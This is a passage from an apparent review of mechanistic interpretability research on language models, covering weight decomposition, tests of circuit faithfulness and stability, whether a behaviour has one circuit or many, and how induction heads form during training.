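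The parts matched the known classes of heads. One part in a duplicate-token head, for repeated names, and another in an induction head both fed an S-inhibition head, which steers the name movers away from the repeated name. Deleting one pair of query and key parts from the S-inhibition head's weights greatly reduced its attention to the repeated name. This traces the circuit to parts of weight matrices that a researcher can edit. The parts are still fairly broad, since the induction head has one for the token after any name, while the circuit needs the token after *John*.

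### Two sparse factors instead of one dense matrix

Yan and colleagues do not learn which parts each input needs. Their sparse weight decomposition approximates a matrix as $W \approx AB$, where both factors consist largely of zeros. Column *i* of *A* and row *i* of *B* form one unit, which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The factors solve

$$\min_{A,B}\;\mathbb{E}_h\,\|hW - hAB\|^2 \quad\text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B$$

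where *h* is a sample of the activations that enter the matrix. The program improves *A* and *B* in turn. It can also fit the weights directly, without any activations, which in principle would allow researchers to decompose every checkpoint of a training run.

A few thousand tokens were enough to closely approximate one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, while the transcoder and a modified VPD needed about a million. The resulting circuits for four tasks, including IOI, also had fewer connections. Results were similar in Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and for one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen3.5-27B is the largest model in any of these studies, but the test covers only a tiny fraction of its weights.

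Counting connections partly favours the method by definition, because a subcomponent of the GPT-2 matrix with no zeros in its two vectors has 3,840 connections, however simple its role. Yan and colleagues report that their circuits also contain fewer units, which is a fairer comparison. When they split the same matrix exactly into dense factors, the circuits needed more connections, so factorising the matrix is not enough without zeros in the factors.

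When sparse approximations replaced every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, their errors accumulated and the loss reached 3.90. Retraining the nonzero entries on 20.6 million tokens lowered the loss to 3.44, matching the paper's weight-sparse GPT-2, which was trained from scratch on 2.9 billion tokens. But the retrained entries no longer only approximate the original weights, so circuits found in this version may differ from those in GPT-2.

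There is also little evidence yet on what the units mean. Yan and colleagues examined six units from a circuit for comparing numbers and linked four to numbers, quantities or measurements. Cao and colleagues say sparse weight decomposition has limited interpretability.

### Cost against fidelity

| Method | What the parts must reproduce | Largest test |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | final predictions under random masks | GPT-2 small, two sentences |
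| VPD | final predictions under random and harmful masks | whole model, 67 million parameters |
| Targeted | final predictions on chosen text | 12-layer model, two phrases |
| Activation-supported | each matrix's output | all of GPT-2 small; one matrix of Qwen-3-8B |
| Sparse factors | each matrix's output | all of GPT-2 small; one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B |

Yan and colleagues left the original VPD out of their circuit comparison because it never came close enough to the original model's loss, even after much longer training. Cao and colleagues found that its parts scored close to chance on interpretability in the larger models, even when they ignored small importances, as Bushnaq and colleagues do. Training VPD to also reproduce the matrix's output made its parts somewhat easier to interpret, but they were still much less interpretable than those they were compared with.

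Two problems weaken these comparisons. Both teams ran VPD on single matrices of models that its developers had not studied, and Bushnaq and colleagues say that several of its settings usually need extensive tuning for each new model. The reported losses also measure different things. Before any circuit search, every input uses all the units in *A* and *B*, whereas VPD keeps only a few subcomponents for each input. That selection causes most of the increase in VPD's loss. With all its subcomponents present, the loss is within 0.01 of the original model's.

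The teams also disagree about what makes a part faithful. Yan and colleagues and Cao and colleagues judge parts by how well they reproduce a matrix's output. Bushnaq and colleagues object that this output includes interference the model never uses, so a perfect copy would contain more than the mechanism. They require that the unneeded parts can be removed in any combination, which neither of the other methods trains for. If they are right, the other methods' parts, which take less compute to find, may fail when a researcher combines explanations of different inputs. But a long enough search can still find removals that break Bushnaq and colleagues' own decomposition, and they have not settled how much robustness is enough. They suggest that, in practice, parts should survive the removals researchers are likely to make, on the inputs they care about.

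## How can a proposed circuit be tested?

Whether a circuit consists of heads, features or pieces of weight matrices, researchers test it by removing parts of the model and measuring what the rest can still do. Let $m(S)$ be the average score on a task, such as the logit difference, when the parts in $S$ work normally and the experimenter ablates all the others. If $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ contains no parts, a circuit $C$ has

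$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{m(M)-m(M\setminus C)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Sufficiency is the ratio that the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark calls faithfulness. Strictly speaking, though, a circuit that scores well above 1 is not faithful, because it no longer matches the model.

A circuit is complete if it includes every part that the model uses for the task. Removing a complete circuit should therefore hurt performance about as much as removing every part of the model, so $m(M\setminus C) \approx m(\varnothing)$. An incomplete circuit can also pass this test, because when the task depends on a chain of parts, removing one of them ends the behaviour even if the proposed circuit omits all the others.

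A circuit is minimal if each of its parts matters. If $s(C,x)$ is the circuit's score on prompt $x$, the effect of removing edge $e$ is

$$\delta(e,C) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\big|\,s(C,x) - s(C\setminus e,\,x)\,\big|$$

An edge that raises the score by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has no effect on the average, but its $\delta$ is 1.

These measures can disagree. Suppose a model's logit difference is 4 normally and 0 with everything ablated. A circuit of five heads produces a logit difference of 3.6 alone, so its sufficiency is 3.6/4 = 0.9. When those heads are removed, three backup heads compensate and the rest of the model still produces 3.2, so the circuit's necessity is only (4 − 3.2)/4 = 0.2. If removing all eight heads lowers the logit difference to 0.2, adding the backups to the circuit raises its necessity to 0.95. But the backups then look redundant, because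 deleting one changes nothing while the main heads still work.

### Small changes to the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then retested several published circuits, including the one for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. The IOI circuit originally scored 87% in a test that replaced the outputs of whole attention heads with their averages at particular token positions.

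| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Insert values from another prompt instead of averages | lower |
| Ablate at every token position | lower |
| Take the averages over more prompts | higher |
| Use only prompts that begin with the repeated name | higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | much higher |

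The last change matters because the ratio's denominator is tiny on some prompts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.6 and 0.5. Both pairs add up to 4.1, so the ratio of the averages is 100%. The ratios for the individual prompts are 90% and 500%, which average 295%.

Some prompts in the IOI test scored tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) later found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that such extremes mostly occur where the full model barely prefers the right answer. The absolute gap between circuit and model tends to be smaller on those prompts. This explains the extremes better than it explains the wide spread that Miller and colleagues also saw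 among the middle half of prompts.

Testing nodes instead of edges can also make a circuit look better than it is. ACDC and similar methods select particular edges, but many evaluations keep every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one edge in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping these extra edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points on a copying task in Pythia models. In the IOI result, by contrast, testing edges gave a higher score than testing heads. Extra edges can raise or lower the score, because some, like those from the negative name movers, make the right answer less likely. A circuit defined by its edges should therefore be tested with all other edges cut.

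### Models whose circuits are known

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. One such program calculates what proportion of the characters so far are *x*.

The correct circuit still depends on the type of ablation. In this model, one edge from the input to an attention head carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. Zeroing the edge destroys that information, but inserting values from another prompt leaves it intact, so the edge looks unnecessary. Conmy and colleagues had included the edge in their reference circuit, so ACDC appeared to fail when it used values from another prompt. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit that matched the ablation, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly.

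InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained by gradient descent to follow chosen circuits, so their weights are more like those of ordinary models. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes one of them, an IOI model with a known circuit. Success on either kind of model shows that a method can find a circuit when the designers have built in a single clean algorithm, but the method may still not work on GPT-2's backup heads or on its parts that serve many purposes.

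### Which published circuits pass?

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher.
- **Independence.** After the circuit's removal, the scores of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
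- **Minimality.** Each edge should matter more than at least 90% of the edges in random paths added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to two Tracr circuits and four that researchers had found by hand:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Variable names in Python documentation, in a small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
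| IOI, in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Numbers above 17 in "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

Passing either of the first two tests means only that the data revealed no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real one. The failures are also less serious than they seem, because the two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But they were larger than necessary, since about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and half of those in the other could be removed with little loss.

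One result suggests caution about necessity scores. When ablation used swapped prompts, removing either GPT-2 circuit changed the model's behaviour more than ablating the entire model did. This did not happen when ablation used zeroing.

These tests don't show whether removing a circuit also worsens the model's performance on other tasks, or whether repeating the search would find the same circuit. Since 2024, researchers have mostly turned to these two questions.

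### When other parts take over

Self-repair also occurs outside the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found it between whole layers and called it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues, whose method JuntaLearner patches heads in groups, explain the problem with a standard philosophical example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway, so comparing the outcomes suggests that her throw made no difference. It does make a difference if one assumes that Billy's rock misses. In a model, the equivalent is to pin later heads at their original values:

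$$\text{effect}(A;\,W) = Y(x) - Y\big(x;\; A \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow x\big)$$

Here $Y$ is the logit difference on prompt $x$, $A$ is a set of heads with values patched in from the partner prompt $x'$, and $W$ is a set of later heads that keep their values from $x$. JuntaLearner averages this effect over many choices of $A$ and, optionally, $W$.

Because removing a circuit can also break machinery that every task needs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues subtract the average damage to other tasks from the necessity score, which gives a net score. They tested three models on five tasks each in October 2026, giving small circuits more weight:

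| Method | Sufficiency | Necessity | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of each head | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner does only slightly better than patching each head separately. Its larger advantage comes from choosing the best settings for each task and measure, which favours JuntaLearner. It is faster than exact patching on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, but slower on the two smaller ones. On the slowest task for Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14–16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching.

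On Qwen3-1.7B, the circuits found by EAP-IG scored as well on necessity as those found by the best methods on four of five tasks. But their net score was negative on three tasks, because the same heads appeared in the circuits for different tasks.

Training on groups of heads instead of single heads helped in all three models. Pinning is the part of the method that most directly prevents self-repair, but pinning all the eligible later heads lowered all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama and improved only the net score in Qwen3.

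### Would a second search find the same circuit?

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was about half the mean effect, even with exact patching. With EAP's approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

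They then repeated whole searches in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and compared the resulting edge sets with the Jaccard index:

$$J(E_1,E_2) = \frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}$$

One experiment used 100 new datasets drawn from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. The average index of overlap between circuits was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The average was 0.79 for freshly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, though the paraphrase test covered only two of the three tasks.

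Changing the settings had a larger effect. For the task of choosing a later year, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges in the chat version of Llama, with an index of only 0.086. Because the circuits differed in size, the index could not have exceeded 0.36. Some of the unstable circuits also matched the full model poorly. The IOI circuits in the same model had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that work.

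Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating every search on at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average index is above 0.8. As another remedy, Bayat Makou and colleagues repeat the search and keep only the edges that most runs select.

Wu and colleagues instead improve the score itself. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average slope of the output. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the slope at each step by the change in that step:

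$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\bigg|_k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k)$$

Here $a^k$ is the activation at step $k$ between the two prompts, and $L$ is the output measure. Suppose an activation rises by 3 while the slope is 2, then by 1 while the slope is 0. The output rises by 6, which is what CEAP gives. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 4 by the average slope of 1, giving 4. Wu and colleagues proved that when an output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by the true effect of patching each one, whereas EAP-IG may not. In four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the circuits CEAP found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were about as faithful.

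Even with better scoring, the circuit found for a task can depend on how the prompts are worded. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates for subject-verb agreement whose circuits had almost no edges in common. Méloux and colleagues found high overlap between circuits for paraphrases, but they averaged each circuit over a whole dataset, while Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, so the two results may be compatible.

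*Certified Circuits* presents a method for finding circuits that provably stay the same under a limited number of edits to the dataset. The method combines the results of searches on random subsets of the dataset, and abstains on components whose place in the circuit is too uncertain. The guarantee does not show that the circuit is correct, since a search can make the same mistake every time.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

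A model with $n$ parts has $2^n$ possible circuits, too many to check one by one when $n$ is large. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find the smallest circuit in every network. For many versions of the problem, none can even guarantee a good approximation. The proofs concern multilayer perceptrons with single neurons as the parts, and they cover the worst case, so trained networks may be easier.

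Weaker forms of minimality take less work. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades and illustrate them with a toy network. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six parts that compute

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=0$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means addition in which 1 + 1 = 0. The network adds all six parts this way, and everything cancels except $x_2$.

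| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one of the parts breaks it | all six parts |
| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | no working circuit is smaller | $v_1$ |

The second example looks minimal if you test one part at a time, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together does no harm. Binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit in about $\log_2 n$ tests, or 15 for GPT-2 small's 32,500 edges. Finding a locally minimal circuit can take on the order of $n^2$ tests, or about a billion for the same model.

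If adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, then removing parts one by one in a single pass, as ACDC does, produces a subset-minimal circuit. Ordinary scores don't guarantee this condition. For example, adding a negative name mover can lower a circuit's score.

Hadad and colleagues also replaced sampled tests with proofs. They connected a network and its circuit to a shared input, then used verification software to bound the difference between the two outputs for every input within a small distance of the chosen ones. On four image datasets, circuits from ordinary sampled tests stayed within the bound in 10–47% of cases. Certified circuits always did, and were slightly larger, with an average of 19 parts instead of 16 on the CIFAR-10 photographs. But finding one of those circuits took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second. The method was tested on small vision models,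 and current verification software cannot handle large language models.

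## Does each behaviour have one circuit or many?

Researchers usually write about "the IOI circuit" or "the induction circuit", as if each behaviour had one mechanism. Unstable search results don't refute this assumption, because a noisy method can miss a circuit that exists. Chen and colleagues use the name "functional anisotropy hypothesis" for the assumption that each function of a model has a unique, or nearly unique, mechanism. They point out that the usual tests rely on it. Benchmarks with planted circuits have one correct answer, and benchmarks that reward small circuits are based on the assumption that more pruning leads towards a single essential core.

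### Every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can check every possible circuit in a language model, but it is feasible in a tiny network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit of neurons and edges with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 of these circuits made no mistakes.

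They then tried to read each of the 85 circuits as a set of logic gates. A single neuron can be read in several ways. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. It is an OR gate with a cutoff of 0.5 and an AND gate with a cutoff of 1.5. Both readings can fit the circuit if other neurons supply the information that each reading leaves out. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, or more than 45,000 in total for six hidden neurons.

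Starting from an algorithm did not narrow down the possible explanations. The team took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched their variables under the swaps used in causal abstraction. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in all.

The number of circuits is somewhat inflated, because adding one harmless edge to a circuit makes it count as a second circuit. But the team reports that more than one explanation remained even when they preferred the simplest. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that began with a circuit rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This may matter for language models, whose weights serve many tasks.

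A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Combining any of these with all the earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many.

### Two circuits that share 96 edges

Chen and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-2 small. They used DiscoGP to find sets of edges that do a task with everything else at zero. After finding one circuit $R$, they ran the search again with an extra penalty for reusing its edges:

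$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

Here $\sigma(l_e)$ is the probability of keeping edge $e$. For indirect object identification (IOI), this produced one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289, and both predicted the right name every time. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appear in either. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. On eight other sets of prompts, covering grammar and Python documentation, the overlap was 5–11%.

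Most of the divergence comes from the penalty. Without it, two IOI searches from different random starts shared 18.5% of their edges. The two low-overlap circuits also have many more components in common than edges, proportionally. Each includes about 70% of the model's heads and MLPs, and 64% of the components in at least one circuit are in both. So the circuits differ mainly in how their components connect.

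The team then ran 20 searches with the penalty. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core. However, each circuit keeps only about 3% of the model's edges, so 20 random circuits of that size would have no edges in common. Together the 20 circuits used 7,382 edges, roughly half as many as random sets of the same size would cover, which means the searches repeatedly selected certain parts of the model.

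Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. If the model is close to linear around the prompts in question, a circuit's effect on the logits is the sum of its edges' effects, so different sets of edges can have the same effect. For example, edges that add 3 and 2 to a logit difference do the same as edges that add 4 and 1. They argue that superposition makes such coincidences likely because so many contributions add up in the same space.

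To make this precise, they list a circuit's effects on all $D$ logits of interest, across all the prompts, and divide the range of possible lists into boxes of width $\delta$. If $B$ is the largest effect of any edge, there are at most

$$K = \left(\left\lceil\frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil+1\right)^{D}$$

boxes for circuits with $s$ edges. A model with $E$ edges has $\binom{E}{s}$ such circuits. If that number is larger than $K$, at least two circuits must fall in the same box and have nearly the same effect. If it is much larger, two of them must also have few edges in common.

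The argument has two gaps. First, each new prompt multiplies the number of boxes, so with enough prompts, two circuits are no longer guaranteed to share one. Second, a shared box shows only that two circuits behave like each other, and both could fail at the task. The theorem assumes that they also behave like the full model.

### Does the intact model use these circuits?

Chen and colleagues argue that many sets of edges can do the task, and that the alternatives are already active in normal operation, unlike GPT-2's backup heads, which take over only after damage. Their own removal test makes the second claim doubtful. Deleting the 1,158-edge circuit from the model cuts accuracy to 46%, about chance, even though the damaged model still contains 93% of the other circuit's edges. If that circuit were a second mechanism working in parallel, the model should still be able to do the task. Either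 the 96 shared edges are essential, or the thousands of other remaining edges interfere with the second circuit. Because DiscoGP trains each circuit so that removing it will ruin performance, the search may also have picked edges for that effect.

A circuit can be very different from the model it came from. In an extreme case, the team searched the edges common to many IOI circuits and found three that choose the right name 86.7% of the time. They form a chain from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of a late attention head (head 7 in layer 10), and then to the output. This head is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which normally attend to *Mary* and lower that name's logit.

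None of the circuit's three edges reaches the head's queries or keys, so the head attends equally to every token. If it still lowers the logit of each name it attends to, it lowers *John*'s logit more than *Mary*'s, because *John* appears twice and *Mary* once. This would explain how such a small circuit can do the task, but the head's effect would be the reverse of its usual one. Drori saw something similar in weight-sparse models, where a pruned circuit worked although its head no longer attended to the name.

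Chen and colleagues also cut the three edges from the intact model. Cutting any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, and cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. They conclude that no single edge is indispensable. But the three edges form a chain, and cutting any one of them breaks it, so the intact model can do without the whole chain. The damage from the second cut must come through other routes that use the same components.

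When the team banned all three edges, the search found no circuit that was more than 80% accurate on IOI as a whole. It did find good circuits for each order of the names separately. That is weak evidence of an alternative mechanism, because when the order is fixed, a circuit can succeed by always repeating the first name, or always the second.

Some of the variety among circuits also comes from requiring them to reproduce only part of the model's output. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI from several random starts. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their edges when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every token.

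### Different circuits, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues come to a different conclusion from similar evidence. Their task is to copy a token from earlier in a random sequence, as in *A B C D … A B C*, where the next token is *D*. They sorted tokens into four bands by how often each occurs in the models' training text, and added a fifth condition that mixes the bands. The copying rule is the same in all five conditions. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

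There is only weak evidence that the models have special circuitry for rare tokens. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer tokens were bigger, and circuits for different bands shared fewer edges than circuits for the same band. But the difference in overlap was small, and repeating the search on the same band also changed many edges.

The team then tested whether the differences mattered. They started with a strict core of the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added edges from one band's circuit. The added edges raised accuracy on the other bands by 81–97% as much as on their own, which is little sign that they were specialised. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strict core lacked. The strict core still contains the copying mechanism. In the largest model, it includes all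 25 heads that attend as induction heads do.

The strict core is far from complete, though. In the largest model, it keeps only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy when edges are tested. Testing whole nodes instead raises this by 85 points, which would make the core look almost sufficient. In the smallest model, the gain is 22 points.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped residual-stream vectors between prompts at the final token. In the four larger models, the output matched the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. The swaps worked best late in the network, where the model may already have computed the answer. They show that the bands share a format for the answer, but are weaker evidence that the bands share the steps leading to it.

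A method that never detects specialisation would give the same results, so the team built a case where specialisation exists. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt tells the model either to copy from the prompt or to ignore it and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged copying and ablating MLPs damaged the memorised answers, so the rules depended on different components. The search and transfer tests detected the difference in all six:

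| Setting | Edge overlap, same condition | Edge overlap, different conditions | Gain that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Copying, Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |
| Two-rule control | 0.79 | 0.21 | −6% |

This makes the result for copying much more convincing, although small models with two deliberately separate rules are an easy case. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement also found that 94–99% of the gain carried over. In all of these experiments, ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all token positions together, so it would miss two bands using the same edge at different positions.

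### Many mechanisms, or many samples of one?

If a circuit is a set of edges, both studies show that one behaviour has many. They disagree about what the circuits represent. Chen and colleagues see a collection of competing mechanisms, while Bayat Makou and colleagues see one computation that the search describes differently each time. (Jingcheng Niu worked on both studies.)

Bayat Makou and colleagues separate three possible causes: a search may be unstable, a single computation may have several small subgraphs that reproduce it equally well, or the model may contain several independent pathways. They say their results support the first two but cannot establish the third, because that would require removing several circuits from the same model in a targeted way.

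For copying, their reading is better supported, because they tested what the circuits do as well as which edges they contain. But they never penalised overlap, so they may have missed circuits that share fewer edges, like those Chen and colleagues found. For IOI, it is not yet known whether circuits with few edges in common carry out the same steps. GPT-2's backup heads show that the model itself has some redundancy. Two circuits with different edges may still use the same mechanism, and Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing each circuit on the other's inputs before claiming that the mechanisms are separate.

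### One circuit that mixes several mechanisms

The opposite mistake is also possible. Most methods average their scores over a whole dataset and return one circuit, even if the model handles different prompts in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by combining unrelated tasks. One was addition. Another was entity binding, in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them. They used EAP-IG on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and kept the top 5% of edges:

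| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scores as well as the separate ones, so its high scores don't show that it contains two mechanisms. Of its edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

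They then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI with three people instead of two, and tested each circuit on related variants. Among 136 pairs of variants across three models, both circuits worked on each other's prompts in 43 cases, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The 7 cases where neither worked are the best evidence of distinct mechanisms. The 86 where only one worked are harder to interpret, because one circuit may contain everything the other needs plus something extra.

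To address this, Rai and colleagues group the prompts before they search for circuits. They score every edge separately on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and find one circuit per cluster. The clustering separated prompts from different tasks perfectly. For the seven pairs with mutual failures, it also put most prompts of the two variants in different clusters, although the researchers had specified the number of clusters. The resulting circuits clearly divided the two variants in four of these seven pairs, and less clearly in a fifth. Circuits from random groups of prompts showed a division in two of the seven. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

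Clustering also depends on edge scores, and the copying experiments show that these can differ even when the computation is the same. Rai and colleagues therefore treat each cluster as a hypothesis and test it by running the cluster's circuit on prompts from the other clusters.

### Do networks have small parts at all?

Some critics doubt that small mechanisms can explain large networks. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, that years of research had failed to give insight into AI behaviour because of a "flawed foundational assumption". In their view, a neural network is a complex system that need not reduce to parts simple enough for people to follow. They note that researchers at Google DeepMind had recently given lower priority to sparse autoencoders, but that decision concerned only one method, which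 could perform poorly even if small mechanisms exist.

Their essay came a month after one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. He sees uses for it beyond research on the models themselves. It could make models usable where the law requires an explanation for a decision, and it could help scientists interpret patterns that AI finds in DNA and protein data.

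The evidence so far supports each side only in part. The bracket-counting circuit in OpenAI's weight-sparse model let researchers correctly predict new mistakes, which would be surprising if small mechanisms explained nothing. But no one has explained a whole language model this way. Most nonzero weights in even the most readable sparse model still lack a short description that passes strict testing, and Anthropic's attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only a minority of prompts. Non-uniqueness is also a different problem from the one Hendrycks and Hiscott describe, because it means a behaviour has too many small explanations rather than none.

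Researchers who still want one full explanation can set stricter requirements for it. Méloux and colleagues suggest using causal abstraction more strictly, so that an explanation must account for every state of the network and anything left out must be excluded for a causal reason. They also favour testing an explanation against several criteria instead of one. Parameter decomposition is a step in this direction, but the parts it finds also vary from one random start to another.

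A more pragmatic response is to accept several explanations and judge each by its use. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a dispute over methods that search for an algorithm's variables by intervening on a network's activations. Critics showed that the interventions can activate normally dormant pathways, which would misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied that the explanation still predicted and controlled the model's behaviour. The two sides wanted different things from an explanation. Classical mechanics also has more than one accepted description, since its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions use different terms but make the same predictions. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call for more scrutiny of the field's assumptions about what counts as an explanation.

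Simon and colleagues expect mathematical theory to describe coarse statistics of networks and their training, as physics does for matter, and interpretability to study particular mechanisms, as biology does for organisms. On this view, studying circuits can be useful even if it never produces a complete account of a model.

Whether a behaviour has one circuit or many matters more for some purposes than for others. An engineer who wants to change one prediction needs only one route that works, but researchers who want to remove a harmful ability, or show that a model lacks one, have to account for every route the model could use.

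## How do circuits form and change during training, and which data drive this?

Circuits form during training, but most of the studies described so far examined only the finished model. To see how circuits develop, researchers can test checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training. Much of this work uses Pythia, a family of language models with 154 public checkpoints for each size.

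### The bump in the loss

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed abruptly, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text, which for large models was perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. During the same period, the models became much better at using context. Before this change, their loss on the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 lower than on the 50th. Afterwards the gap stayed at about 0.4, which means that the right token was typically about 1.5 times as probable at the later position.

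The loss normally falls more and more slowly as training goes on, but in this window it briefly fell faster, leaving the only visible bump in the curve. In the same window, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, which repeats the name. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted "Dursley", which had followed "Mrs" earlier in the paragraph.

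The bump did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it also appeared when the team trained small models on other data. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, had no bump. The team then changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

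Training adjusts $\alpha$ separately for each head. In "Mr Dursley was thin. Mr D", the key of *urs* can now include *D* directly, so an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head to supply it. With this change, one-layer models also became good at using context, and deeper models did so earlier in training than they had without it. This suggests that when models normally become good at using context depends partly on how long training takes to build a two-step mechanism.

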